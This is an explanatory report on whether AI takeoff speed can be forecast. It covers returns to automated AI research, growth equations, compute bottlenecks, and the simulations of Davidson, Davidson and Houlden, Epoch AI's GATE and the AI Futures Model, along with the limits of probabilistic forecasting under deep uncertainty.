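# Can takeoff speed be forecast? Returns to AI research, compute bottlenecks and the limits of probability

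## Takeoff speed and the kinds of uncertainty a forecast can carry

Takeoff speed is how fast AI capabilities would grow once AI systems do much of the work of AI research. Each forecaster chooses a starting level of research automation and a higher one, and estimates the pace of growth from the first to the second. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote as early as 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any human could design still better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

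For decades, discussion of takeoff speed was speculation about machines that nobody could build. AI companies now use their own systems to write code and run experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic. AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026. In August they completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. The company reported these figures itself, and they do not measure how much faster the research went as a result.

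Takeoff speed matters because it determines how much time people have to react. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built an early formal model of takeoff. According to the longer *Takeoff speeds report* behind it, a fast takeoff would leave less time for people to notice warning signs, for researchers to do safety work on systems that resemble dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous, and for rivals to catch up with the leader.

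### How AI could speed up AI research

Most forecasts rest on the software feedback loop, in which better AI software supplies more or better automated researchers, who improve the software further, while the stock of chips stays fixed. "Software" covers algorithms, code, data and ways of working. There is a similar hardware loop, since AI can help design chips, but it is slower because factories take years to build, while a better model can be used almost at once. The software loop is complete at full automation of AI research, when AI systems can do every task in the field at least as well as human researchers, at no greater cost.

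Automating AI research does not guarantee that progress will speed up. The number of automated researchers grows, but the easy discoveries run out, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Economists describe such effects with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If a restaurant with 1% more cooks serves 0.4% more meals, the elasticity of meals with respect to cooks is 0.4.

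*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats the loop as a chain of elasticities and multiplies them together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% better algorithms make AI models 0.8% more capable, and that models that are 1% more capable find improvements 0.9% faster. The loop's strength is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The paper adds a term for how past discoveries directly help or hinder new ones. If the total exceeds 1, progress keeps speeding up.

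The elasticity of substitution is a different quantity with a similar name. It measures how easily one input can replace another. A bakery with two ovens gains a lot from a second baker and very little from a twentieth, because bakers cannot replace ovens. When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, the scarcer input limits output however much of the other the bakery adds. The worry in AI research is that computing power may limit progress in the same way, even if the number of researchers grows.

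Computing power, or compute, has three uses in this story:

- Training compute produces the models that a company releases.
- Experimental compute tests research ideas. It takes the largest share: Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments.
- Inference compute runs finished models, including any that work as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much of it goes to research.

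The number of automated researchers could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million automated researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This calculation assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's systems do. It also doesn't address where the automated researchers would get the chips for their experiments.

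### Different clocks for the same event

Davidson estimated how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. AI can "readily" automate a task if firms could profitably use it for that task within a year of making this a priority, and if there are enough chips to run all the copies needed. His simulations gave a median of 2.9 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5. He called the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary, though 5% might reflect a single success such as automated driving, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the world.

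The same simulations give a longer median, 4.3 years, for tasks in software and hardware research alone, even though Davidson thinks these tasks may be easier for AI than most. Because they are easier, the measured period starts earlier. By the time AI can do a fifth of the work in the general economy, it may already do most of the work of AI research, so the period for the general economy starts when progress is already quick.

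The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), used "takeoff" to mean the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson's work also includes a best guess for this period, which is less than a year. One could therefore accurately report his forecast as three years, four years or less than one. None of these figures requires a sudden jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares the forecast to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous and the descent is still terrifying.

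The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures, uses a different start and end point for takeoff. Takeoff starts with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. A later update from AI Futures restates this milestone as the point when the company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Takeoff ends at superintelligence, when, at virtually all cognitive tasks, the gap between the AI and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, ran the model with his own parameter values and got a 26% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year and a 43% chance that it lasts less than three. He then raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy.

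Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, instead measure how many years' worth of AI progress, at the recent pace, would happen in a single year. This measure has the advantage of not requiring an agreed definition of superintelligence, but it depends on agreement about the recent pace, which has been changing.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress is self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labor or chips. The answer would not tell us when anything will happen, even if it were yes. Their rough calibration suggests that AI progress is not self-sustaining today, although the feedback appears to be strengthening.

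These four measures concern what AI can do, while others concern its effect on the economy. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. AI capabilities can improve without a matching rise in output, because regulation can hold back a capable system and cognitive labor cannot replace physical materials. In Davidson's model, unlimited cognitive labor with the existing buildings, machines and technology raises world output only about fourfold. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, a post from a project called Modeling Transformative AI Risk, uses "takeoff speed" only for economic growth after human-level AI has matured. According to its summary of well-known views, the economist Robin Hanson rejects an intelligence explosion but expects an economy that doubles every few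 weeks or months.

So Davidson's forecast of three years and Lifland's 30% chance of under one year can't be compared directly. A comparison would require estimating where the Automated Coder falls on Davidson's scale of automated tasks and how far superintelligence lies beyond the end of that scale. The forecasts also hold different things constant. Davidson lets AI spending and chip quality rise during takeoff, and AI Futures lets the project's compute grow, whereas Cunningham and colleagues hold outside inputs fixed to isolate the feedback loop. Converting one measure into another requires a model of AI progress, and the forecasters disagree partly about which model to use.

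### Infinity and a large speed-up

The phrase "intelligence explosion" also causes confusion because researchers define it differently. Cunningham and colleagues use it in a mathematical sense, for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues mean a dramatic acceleration that fits years of advances into months or less.

A calculation by Chan and colleagues shows how the two senses are related. In it, software quality first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, about 17 months in, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and advances that would have taken a year at the original pace take about five weeks, which is an explosion in their sense. If the same pattern continued forever, the doubling times would shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than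 19 months (4.5 divided by 0.24), and on paper software quality would pass every finite value before then.

A reader can take the first 17 months seriously without believing in the infinity. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers must solve some problems one after another and that hardware can only run so fast, so the equation has to fail at some point. The important question is how far progress gets before then. Cunningham and colleagues expect that AI may produce temporary "growth spurts". For example, if the routines that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip already run at 50% of their maximum efficiency, AI could improve them very quickly, but only by a factor of two.

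Self-sustaining acceleration can also be very slight. If each doubling took 99% as long as the last, ten doublings would raise the pace of progress by only about a tenth. Chan and colleagues regard self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for an explosion in their sense, but that requirement may be slightly too strong. A company that quickly went from thousands of human researchers to millions of automated ones might do several years of work in one year, even if every later gain came more slowly.

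### From risk to deep uncertainty

All of these forecasts have wide margins, which can reflect different kinds of uncertainty. The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), using "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. The measurement may come from symmetry, as with dice, or from a long record of similar cases. A champagne maker knows roughly what share of the bottles will burst and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no such record, because the decision is too unlike earlier ones. The manufacturer will still judge the odds, perhaps well, but Knight argued that this judgment differs in kind from the champagne maker's percentage.

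*Defining Uncertainty* (Walker et al., 2003) turns Knight's distinction into a scale for analysts who use models to advise on policy. Statistical uncertainty is closest to certainty, and probabilities describe it adequately. Under scenario uncertainty, analysts can set out what might happen but do not understand the mechanisms well enough to say how likely each outcome is. Under recognized ignorance, they do not know the basic relationships, and even their scenarios have a weak basis. The scale ends in total ignorance, where people do not know what they do not know.

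Deep uncertainty is a later and more practical term. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) defined it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND Corporation study on long-term policy, as a situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities of its inputs, or the value of its outcomes. Disagreement alone is enough, so ten experts who each hold a precise probability distribution are still in deep uncertainty as a group if their distributions differ and nobody can show which is right. Disagreement about values bears more on what to do about a takeoff than on how fast it would be.

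It also matters where in a model the uncertainty sits. Suppose you are filling a bath and want to know when it will be full. If the water rises at a steady rate, the only unknown is the flow from the tap, which you can measure in a minute with a jug. This is parameter uncertainty, which means not knowing the value of a number inside a model whose form everyone accepts. But the plug might leak, and leak faster as the water gets deeper, in which case the bath may never fill. Not knowing which equations describe the process is structural uncertainty. Measuring the flow from the tap doesn't resolve it, and watching the first few centimeters of water doesn't help either, because a sound plug and a leaky one look nearly the same while the bath is shallow.

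Takeoff forecasts contain both parameter and structural uncertainty. Davidson's simulations drew many values for the parameters of one model, so their range of 0.8 to 12.5 years (10th to 90th percentile) reflects parameter uncertainty. To allow for structural uncertainty, he then adjusted the results for things the model could not represent, such as abrupt jumps in capability and delays in putting new systems to use. He made this adjustment by judgment rather than calculation, and it widened the range to between 0.3 and 20 years. Model structure also mattered in a related AI Futures forecast of the date of full coding automation. Between April and December 2025 its median moved about three to five years later, and improvements to the model changed the group's views more than new data did.

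Forecasters still state odds on takeoff speed. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the AI Futures forecasters, considers the group's model the best available, but he calls the subject very poorly understood and trusts the model less on takeoff speeds than on dates. His odds could resemble the champagne maker's percentage or be closer to the manufacturer's hunch. Does takeoff speed fall under statistical uncertainty, a set of scenarios without probabilities, or deep uncertainty?

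## The software feedback loop and how its speed depends on a few exponents

The 17-month example from Chan and colleagues comes from an equation that economists use for technological progress in general. The result depends on two exponents, and modest changes to them stretch the 17 months to several years or turn the acceleration into a slowdown.

### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues write the equation as

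dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality, and dA/dt is how much it improves per unit of time. E is research effort, the number of researchers after adjusting for their skill and speed. The exponents β (beta) and λ (lambda) are fixed numbers. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage pace of progress, which is easier to interpret:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. If λ is below 1, the pace less than doubles because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. If β is 1, software that is twice as good improves at half the percentage rate, unless research effort has grown.

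The economist Charles Jones introduced this kind of equation in 1995. In his theory, a fixed number of researchers could not sustain even exponential growth, as the philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Jones argued that technology had kept growing exponentially because the population had grown too. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* later applied the equation to software.

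Jones's account also shows where r, the returns to research, comes from. Suppose research effort grows by 10% a year for a long time. The growth rate of software then settles at λ/β times 10%, and the ratio λ/β is r. If software improves faster than that, the remaining improvements get harder faster than the workforce grows, and the pace drops; if it improves more slowly, the pace picks up. With r at 1.5, software improves by 15% a year and doubles 1.5 times for each doubling of cumulative effort. Researchers can therefore estimate r by comparing the two growth rates, without knowing λ or β separately.

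### Closing the loop

When research is fully automated, the researchers are software, so research effort grows as software improves. Chan and colleagues set E = kA, where k is a constant. This assumption is most convincing when progress reduces the compute needed to run AI models. If a model needs half as much compute for the same work, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers.

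When progress means getting a more capable model from the same training compute, the company has better researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues call it potentially questionable to assume that research effort rises in proportion to this kind of progress, and they say it is unclear how A should weigh the two kinds of improvement. Ord points out that an equation with A as efficiency describes an explosion of labor, not of intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

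Putting kA in place of E gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is another constant. Each doubling of software quality now does two things. It doubles the workforce, which multiplies the pace by 2^λ, and it makes further improvements harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^β. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, or in other words if r is above 1. When r is exactly 1 the two effects cancel, and software keeps improving at a steady percentage pace. When r is below 1 software still improves, but each doubling takes longer than the last. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent on A, 1 + λ − β. That quantity also has its threshold at 1, so the two are easy to confuse.)

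Chan and colleagues' example uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of central estimates for three areas of AI research from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. With these values, doubling software quality multiplies the pace by 2.64 and divides it by 2.01, a net gain of 31%, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency.

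A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, but λ cannot be above 1 if it only reflects duplicated work, as in Ord's account of the theory. The 4.5 months is the pace that mostly human research teams have achieved, so starting from it leaves out any jump in speed when millions of automated researchers begin work.

### Whether progress speeds up, and how fast

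Chan and colleagues work through only this one case. The other rows and the last column of the table below are this report's own calculations, using their equation and the same first doubling time of 4.5 months.

| r | β | Length of each doubling relative to the one before | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 123% | never | – |
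| 1.2 | 1 | 87% | 31 months | 100,000-fold |
| 1.39 (Chan and colleagues) | 1.01 | 76% | 17 months | about 370-fold |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 8 months | 10-fold |
| 1.39 | 0.3 | 92% | 52 months | over 300-million-fold |

With r at 0.7, the pace of progress halves after about 19 months. Ten doublings of software quality take more than 11 years, compared with under four years at a constant pace. Progress continues but keeps slowing, because the work gets harder faster than the automated researchers improve.

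Just above the threshold, small errors in r change the forecast a lot. With β at 1, raising r from 1.1 to 1.2 cuts the time to a tenfold speed-up from about five years to two and a half, while raising it from 1.9 to 2 cuts the time by less than a month. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and for two of their three research areas the 90% credible interval extends below 1.

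The last row has the same r as Chan and colleagues' example but takes three times as long. The exponent λ − β controls the acceleration and equals β(r − 1), so r determines whether progress speeds up and β(r − 1) determines how quickly. With β at 0.3 and λ at 0.42, extra researchers help less and improvements get harder more slowly. The ratio of λ to β is the same as in the example, but the difference between them is only about a third as large.

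This is a problem for forecasting, because comparing growth rates can reveal r without revealing β. A long record of steady progress fits β = 1.01 and β = 0.3 equally well if λ/β is the same. To tell them apart, forecasters would need good data on how the pace of progress responded when research effort suddenly grew or shrank.

The slower rows also need much more room for improvement. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as software nears its limits. If software could improve only 10,000-fold, then with r at 1.2 and β at 1, progress would reach about six times its initial speed but never ten times.

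### What the form of the equation builds in

Ord asks what happens if the equation itself has a different form, not just different exponents. Raising A to a fixed power is convenient, but it means that any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that other equations avoid this. For example, if each automated researcher becomes slightly more productive as the workforce grows, in proportion to the logarithm of its size, software quality outgrows every exponential curve but stays finite at every date.

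Ord considers this a narrow possibility on its own, since duplicated work or harder discoveries could easily upset the balance. He gives more weight to how long one trip around the loop takes, which he calls the generation time. The growth equation treats feedback as continuous, as if every small improvement instantly helped with the next. But AI researchers have to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work before it can contribute. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date, so growth can be faster than exponential but can't reach infinity by then, however large the gain per round.

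In a thought experiment from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985), AI takes over the work of doubling computer speeds, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so each round takes half as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings would fit within four years, but only because the rounds shrink towards zero. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times could shrink this way. Once he accounts for progress coming in separate rounds, he regards growth that is faster than exponential but always finite as the default. The standard equation does not allow for such growth.

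Generation time also matters for the finite part of the curve. The ninth doubling in Chan and colleagues' example takes about two weeks, but they note that a training run can currently take three months or more. At that pace, either each new model would have to bring several doublings at once, or much of the progress would have to come from improving existing models.

### A simulation with random inputs

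Davidson and Houlden add a jump in speed at the start and a limit at the end. Their 2025 simulation, published by the research organization Forethought, begins when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast, which raises research labor 900-fold. They assume that the company's compute stays the same and that nobody pauses the work to check its safety.

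Their equation resembles Chan and colleagues' but includes experimental compute. Labor and compute together make up research effort, and because compute is fixed, extra labor adds less. The resulting exponent, p, replaces λ and measures how much faster progress becomes when labor doubles. The returns to research, r, then equal p/β. The median values of p and β are 0.3 and 0.25, so r is 1.2, not far from Chan and colleagues' 1.39.

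Yet the loop accelerates much more in Chan and colleagues' example, where each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, than at Davidson and Houlden's medians, where it takes 97% as long. The two also define a doubling differently. Davidson and Houlden count any improvement as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months by this measure. They started from Epoch AI's estimate of eight or nine months for training efficiency, shortened it to six to include improvements made after the main training run, and then to three because more capable models are worth more than extra copies.

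Davidson and Houlden assume that software can improve only up to a limit, so they lower r by the same amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at that limit. If r starts above 1, progress therefore speeds up until r falls to 1 and then slows down. They run the loop many times, drawing new random values for four inputs each time.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
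| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of more labor on the pace (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Every value in the range is equally likely for the distance to the limits, while every doubling is equally likely for the other parameters. An initial speed-up between 2 and 4, for example, has the same chance as one between 4 and 8.

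### Where the ranges come from

The range for the initial speed-up is based mostly on what AI researchers expect. An earlier survey asked five of them how much such automation would speed up AI progress as a whole. Their answers ran from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden convert this to a speed-up of 10 times for software, because they attribute half of recent progress to software and half to compute. When the researchers estimated separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied a speed-up of 28 times.

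Other researchers thought they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute, and the scenario *AI 2027* derives a speed-up of 21 from that estimate. Davidson and Houlden's equation gives 15 at the median exponents, but this is hardly independent evidence, since they assumed the exponents. They settled on a median of 8, which is lower than most of these figures, because they expect weaker AI systems to have made many of the easy improvements before full automation arrives.

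For r they start at 1.4, an Epoch AI estimate for image-recognition software, and make five adjustments:

- They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable models.
- Improvements made after the main training run raise it to 4.
- Compute for experiments stops growing, which lowers it to 3.
- The scale of the hardware stops growing too, so researchers can no longer collect the easy gains that each new scale offers. This brings it to 1.7.
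- Returns get worse as software approaches its limits, which leaves 1.2 by the time of full automation.

The final range runs from a third of the median to three times it. The median ends up close to where it started only because large adjustments cancel out. Without the doubling for more capable models, the estimate would fall below 1 before the last step. Davidson and Houlden also made an estimate that counts only reductions in running costs and got a value between 1 and 2, but they did not repeat the deductions for fixed compute and hardware in that check.

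They also report a chance of about 60% that progress will accelerate after the initial jump. This estimate reflects their judgment about r and not the simulation, because 58% of the distribution they chose for r lies above 1.

The most speculative input is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden estimate this by comparing AI training with human learning. They put a human lifetime of learning at roughly 10^24 arithmetic operations and suppose that training the first system to reach full automation takes 10^28, or 10,000 times as many. Allowing for error, they say AI software could improve by a factor of 100 to a million before it learns as efficiently as a person.

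They then estimate how far a person is from the best possible learner. The brain has about 10^14 connections between neurons but only about a billion seconds of experience by the age of 30. If it follows the same rules as language models, a smaller brain with more experience could perform as well with a tiny fraction of the computation. With better study material and learning methods included, they put this gap at four to ten orders of magnitude, which brings the total to 6 to 16. They count each order of magnitude as a year of AI progress, because training compute, adjusted for better algorithms, has recently grown about tenfold a year.

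Davidson and Houlden say that this estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork. A LessWrong reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* noticed that their upper estimates for the gains beyond human learning added up to 14 orders of magnitude, not the 12 they had stated. They had already lowered the upper bound to 10 because the total seemed extremely high and some gains might overlap, and Davidson kept it there when he corrected the sum.

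Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence about the value of p, and they consider it less important than the other three inputs. It still affects the pace. With r at 2.5, the speed of progress doubles after about 11 doublings of software if p is 0.15, and after fewer than three if p is 0.6.

### The results and the input that matters most

The simulation gives these chances of fitting several years of AI progress into a short period:

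| Amount of AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round these to 60%, 40%, 20% and 10%, and warn readers not to trust the exact numbers. A "year" of AI progress includes gains from both software and compute. Three such years separated GPT-2 from the first version of ChatGPT. Only software improves in the simulation, so three years of AI progress require six years' worth of software progress. For 30 years of progress to happen in one year, software would have to improve by 30 orders of magnitude, so Davidson and Houlden do not expect this without a major new paradigm.

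They do not rank the inputs, but a simple calculation suggests that the initial speed-up matters most for the one-year results. Suppose software progress jumps to a new speed and stays there. A sixfold jump is enough for three years of AI progress in one year, and their distribution puts the chance of a jump at least that large at 60%, compared with 57% for the same outcome in the simulation. Ten years of progress in one year needs a twentyfold jump, which has a 17% chance, compared with 18% in the simulation. Over a year, the feedback loop barely changes the odds, presumably because the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly offset each other.

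Over four months the feedback matters much more. A constant pace would give a 21% chance of three years of progress and no chance of ten, whereas the simulation gave 41% and 12%. Such bursts happen when progress keeps accelerating after the jump, which requires a high r and limits that are far enough away.

Davidson and Houlden's own variations are consistent with this. Doubling the initial speed-up makes everything happen twice as fast and doubles the peak speed. The distance to the limits has a narrower effect. When Davidson raised the upper bound on gains beyond human learning from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude in the LessWrong discussion, the chance of at least three years of progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of at least ten years rose by about 10 percentage points.

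Another variation starts before full automation and lets the speed-up build gradually over five years. Because it starts earlier, Davidson and Houlden raised the median r to 1.7 and moved the limits three years further away. The chance of at least three years of progress in one year was 59%, compared with 56% in a matching run of the main version, and the chance of at least ten years of progress in one year was 32%, compared with 17%. The new inputs caused the increase, and Davidson explained in the discussion that the gradual version gives a slower takeoff with the same inputs.

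A third variation covers the time needed to train new models, which is part of Ord's generation time. Whenever software progress becomes twice as fast, the company uses one doubling of software quality to halve its training time, so that training does not slow the rest of the work. The results barely change, at 57% for three years of progress in one year and 19% for ten. This variation assumes that a doubling of software quality can always halve training time. Ord doubts that assumption once the rounds become very short, but the modest rates of acceleration in this simulation do not test it much.

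### What the simulation leaves out

Davidson and Houlden call their model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation". It extends past trends smoothly, so it cannot represent a new approach transforming the field, or the current approach ceasing to yield progress soon after full automation. They therefore expect it to understate the chance of extreme results in both directions. Their assumption that r falls steadily as software approaches its limits could also be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse long before that point, perhaps because further progress needs enormous experiments, or they might stay high until software has almost reached its limits.

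The model also doesn't describe how AI systems would improve software. It combines algorithms, training data and methods for using finished models into one number. Critics in the LessWrong discussion objected to this, and one asked where the automated researchers would find more data, since much recent progress came from having enough compute to use text that already existed. Davidson agreed that data was one of the biggest weaknesses of the model and of most thinking about intelligence explosions. AI systems would have to generate training material themselves, though he thought abundant AI labor might produce material better suited to real tasks than internet text.

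The model keeps compute fixed, which affects its results in two ways. Its formula lets labor and experimental compute replace each other fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, and Davidson and Houlden call this an important assumption. If labor is a poorer substitute for compute, progress would be slower than they estimate. But AI companies would probably keep buying chips during a takeoff, which would make it faster. Davidson suggested in the discussion that doubling compute has about the same effect as doubling the initial speed-up, so ten years of progress might take six months instead of twelve. He expected it to have much less effect on the total amount of progress, because software progress slows fairly quickly once r drops below 1.

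## Models of the whole AI development process and their sensitivity

Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts at full automation and keeps the stock of chips fixed. Other models start with today's AI companies and cover the years when AI does only part of the research and companies keep buying chips. An earlier start lets forecasters estimate how much partial automation speeds up the rest of the takeoff, but it also requires many more inputs, and forecasters have to guess a lot of them.

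### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's 2023 forecast came from his Full Takeoff Model, which tracks effective compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a company doubles the compute in its training runs and better algorithms halve the compute needed for the same result, its effective compute quadruples.

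Davidson first estimates how much effective compute it would take to train AI that can do every cognitive task, using the human brain as a guide. He then estimates the effective compute gap, meaning how many times larger this amount is than the amount needed for AI that can do 20% of the tasks. Between these two levels, more effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the work. The model repeats four steps:

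1. Spending, chip quality and algorithms determine how much effective compute goes into the largest training run.
2. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do, and the number of chips determines whether there are enough copies to take those tasks over.
3. AI labor joins human labor and experimental compute in software and hardware research.
4. The research improves algorithms and chips, which raises effective compute in the next round.

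Takeoff time is roughly the gap in effective compute between partial and full automation, divided by how fast effective compute grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, and that effective compute grows tenfold a year. Crossing the gap then takes four years. It takes two years if the gap is 100-fold, or about two years and eight months if the gap stays at 10,000-fold and effective compute grows thirtyfold a year. In the model, the growth rate changes during takeoff because partly automated research and rising spending both affect it.

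A narrower gap makes takeoff faster but can delay full automation. The *Takeoff speeds report* explains that if the compute needed for full automation stays the same, AI reaches the 20% level later, so it spends less time helping with the research that leads to full automation.

Davidson mostly ignores the price of AI labor because he expects AI to be cheaper than people at almost any task it can do. In 2023 a common chip rented for $1 an hour, and ten of them matched a standard estimate of the brain's computing speed, so running a human-sized brain would have cost about $10 an hour. He notes, though, that demand for chips could push the price back up.

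The model also converts AI capabilities into economic growth. One of its measures is the ratio between successive doubling times of world output. If output now doubles every 24 years, and the next two doublings take eight years and two years, the ratios are three and four. Davidson's best guess was that a couple of ratios would be that high and later ones would be slightly below two. He also put the chance of a ratio above eight at more than 20%, and thought it plausible that every ratio would stay below two.

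Davidson's inputs are already out of date. With his own settings, the model originally predicted that AI would be able to do all cognitive tasks in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected. AI Futures found that keeping the same equations and updating only the measured inputs moved the median about a decade earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### What GATE adds on investment

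Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (*GATE*, 2025) calculates investment from economic conditions instead of requiring users to supply it (hence "endogenous"). It combines a compute-based model of AI development with models of automation and economic growth. When AI automates more work, output rises and investment in AI earns higher returns. Investment then increases and buys more compute, which allows AI to automate more work.

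With nothing to slow this loop, investors could buy many years' worth of chips as soon as the returns looked good. *GATE* therefore includes adjustment costs, the extra costs of expanding quickly. If these costs rise with the square of the pace of construction, a company that builds ten data centers in one year pays ten times as much in adjustment costs as one that builds one a year for ten years. Building quickly can still be worthwhile, but only if the returns are high enough.

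How much these adjustment costs slow a takeoff depends on the strength of the software loop, meaning how quickly AI software can improve on the chips that companies already own. If it can improve quickly, the costs cause much less delay than if progress needs ever more chips. A user who varies the costs but keeps the strength of the loop fixed will see only one of these cases.

Epoch AI released *GATE* as an interactive tool for testing different inputs and policies. Each run shows what would follow from a set of assumptions, and has no probability unless the user assigns probabilities to the inputs. AI Futures reports that the median inputs lead to AI that can do almost everything in 2034, but this date doesn't give a takeoff speed. AI Futures also notes that neither Davidson nor Epoch AI claims that their model accurately describes progress after full automation.

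### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, first published in December 2025, focuses on that later period and uses a measured trend instead of the comparison with the brain. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates each system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, such as 80%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The forecasters guess which time horizon would match the Automated Coder, then use the trend in time horizons to estimate how much effective compute it would take to reach it.

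The model has three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder, the second with the Superhuman AI Researcher, and the third with superintelligence. The Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that matches the best human researcher in research taste, which is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

The same formulas apply throughout. Coding labor and experimental compute together determine how many experiments a company can run. Coders who work in parallel get in each other's way, so ten times as many coders speed up coding only about threefold. Research effort is the number of experiments multiplied by the company's research taste, and the growth equation from the previous section gives the resulting improvement in algorithms. Better algorithms and more training compute raise effective compute, which improves the AI's coding and taste.

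In Lifland's original settings, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. AI's research taste rises along this scale as effective compute grows. The company replaces its weakest researchers first, so average taste improves slowly at first, then quickly once AI overtakes most of the staff.

The scale for research taste extends beyond the human range, so that an AI nine standard deviations above the median would choose experiments about 50 times as valuable as the median researcher's. One LessWrong commenter said he had no idea whether this was realistic. The forecasters replied that the model has an upper limit on taste. They also said they had some survey results from 12 people to support the scale within the human range, but there is nobody to survey beyond it.

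Research taste largely determines whether the loop can accelerate without more chips or better coding. With Lifland's median settings from December 2025, doubling effective compute through better software improves AI's research taste by about 19% but makes further improvements about 24% harder to find. Each doubling of research speed therefore takes about 20% longer than the one before. In the previous section's terms, r is about 0.8 when only taste improves. The group's earlier model used r values of 2.77 and 1.56 at different points.

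These figures are medians from simulations that draw from wide ranges. In 38% of the simulations, taste alone is enough to make successive doublings faster. In 17%, the acceleration is at least as strong as in the earlier model, where each doubling took about 70% as long as the last.

A takeoff can still be fairly quick without this kind of acceleration, because the company keeps adding chips. In Lifland's median simulation, about five years pass between the Automated Coder and superintelligence. His own median was two years, less than half as long, because he adjusted for what the model leaves out. Kokotajlo's median was a year and a half, from a quick distribution that he said he had "eyeballed".

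### One input at a time or all at once

AI Futures tested which inputs matter most and put the top five on its website as sliders. A reader who discussed the equations with two of the developers found that the date of the Automated Coder depends heavily on the current doubling time of the time horizon, the horizon that full coding automation requires, and whether later doublings get faster. The time from there to superintelligence depends most on how quickly AI research taste improves with effective compute.

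Several other inputs can lengthen this second period to more than six and a half years. One is how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labor and the same experimental compute. The forecasters' 90% interval for this speedup is 2 to 201 times.

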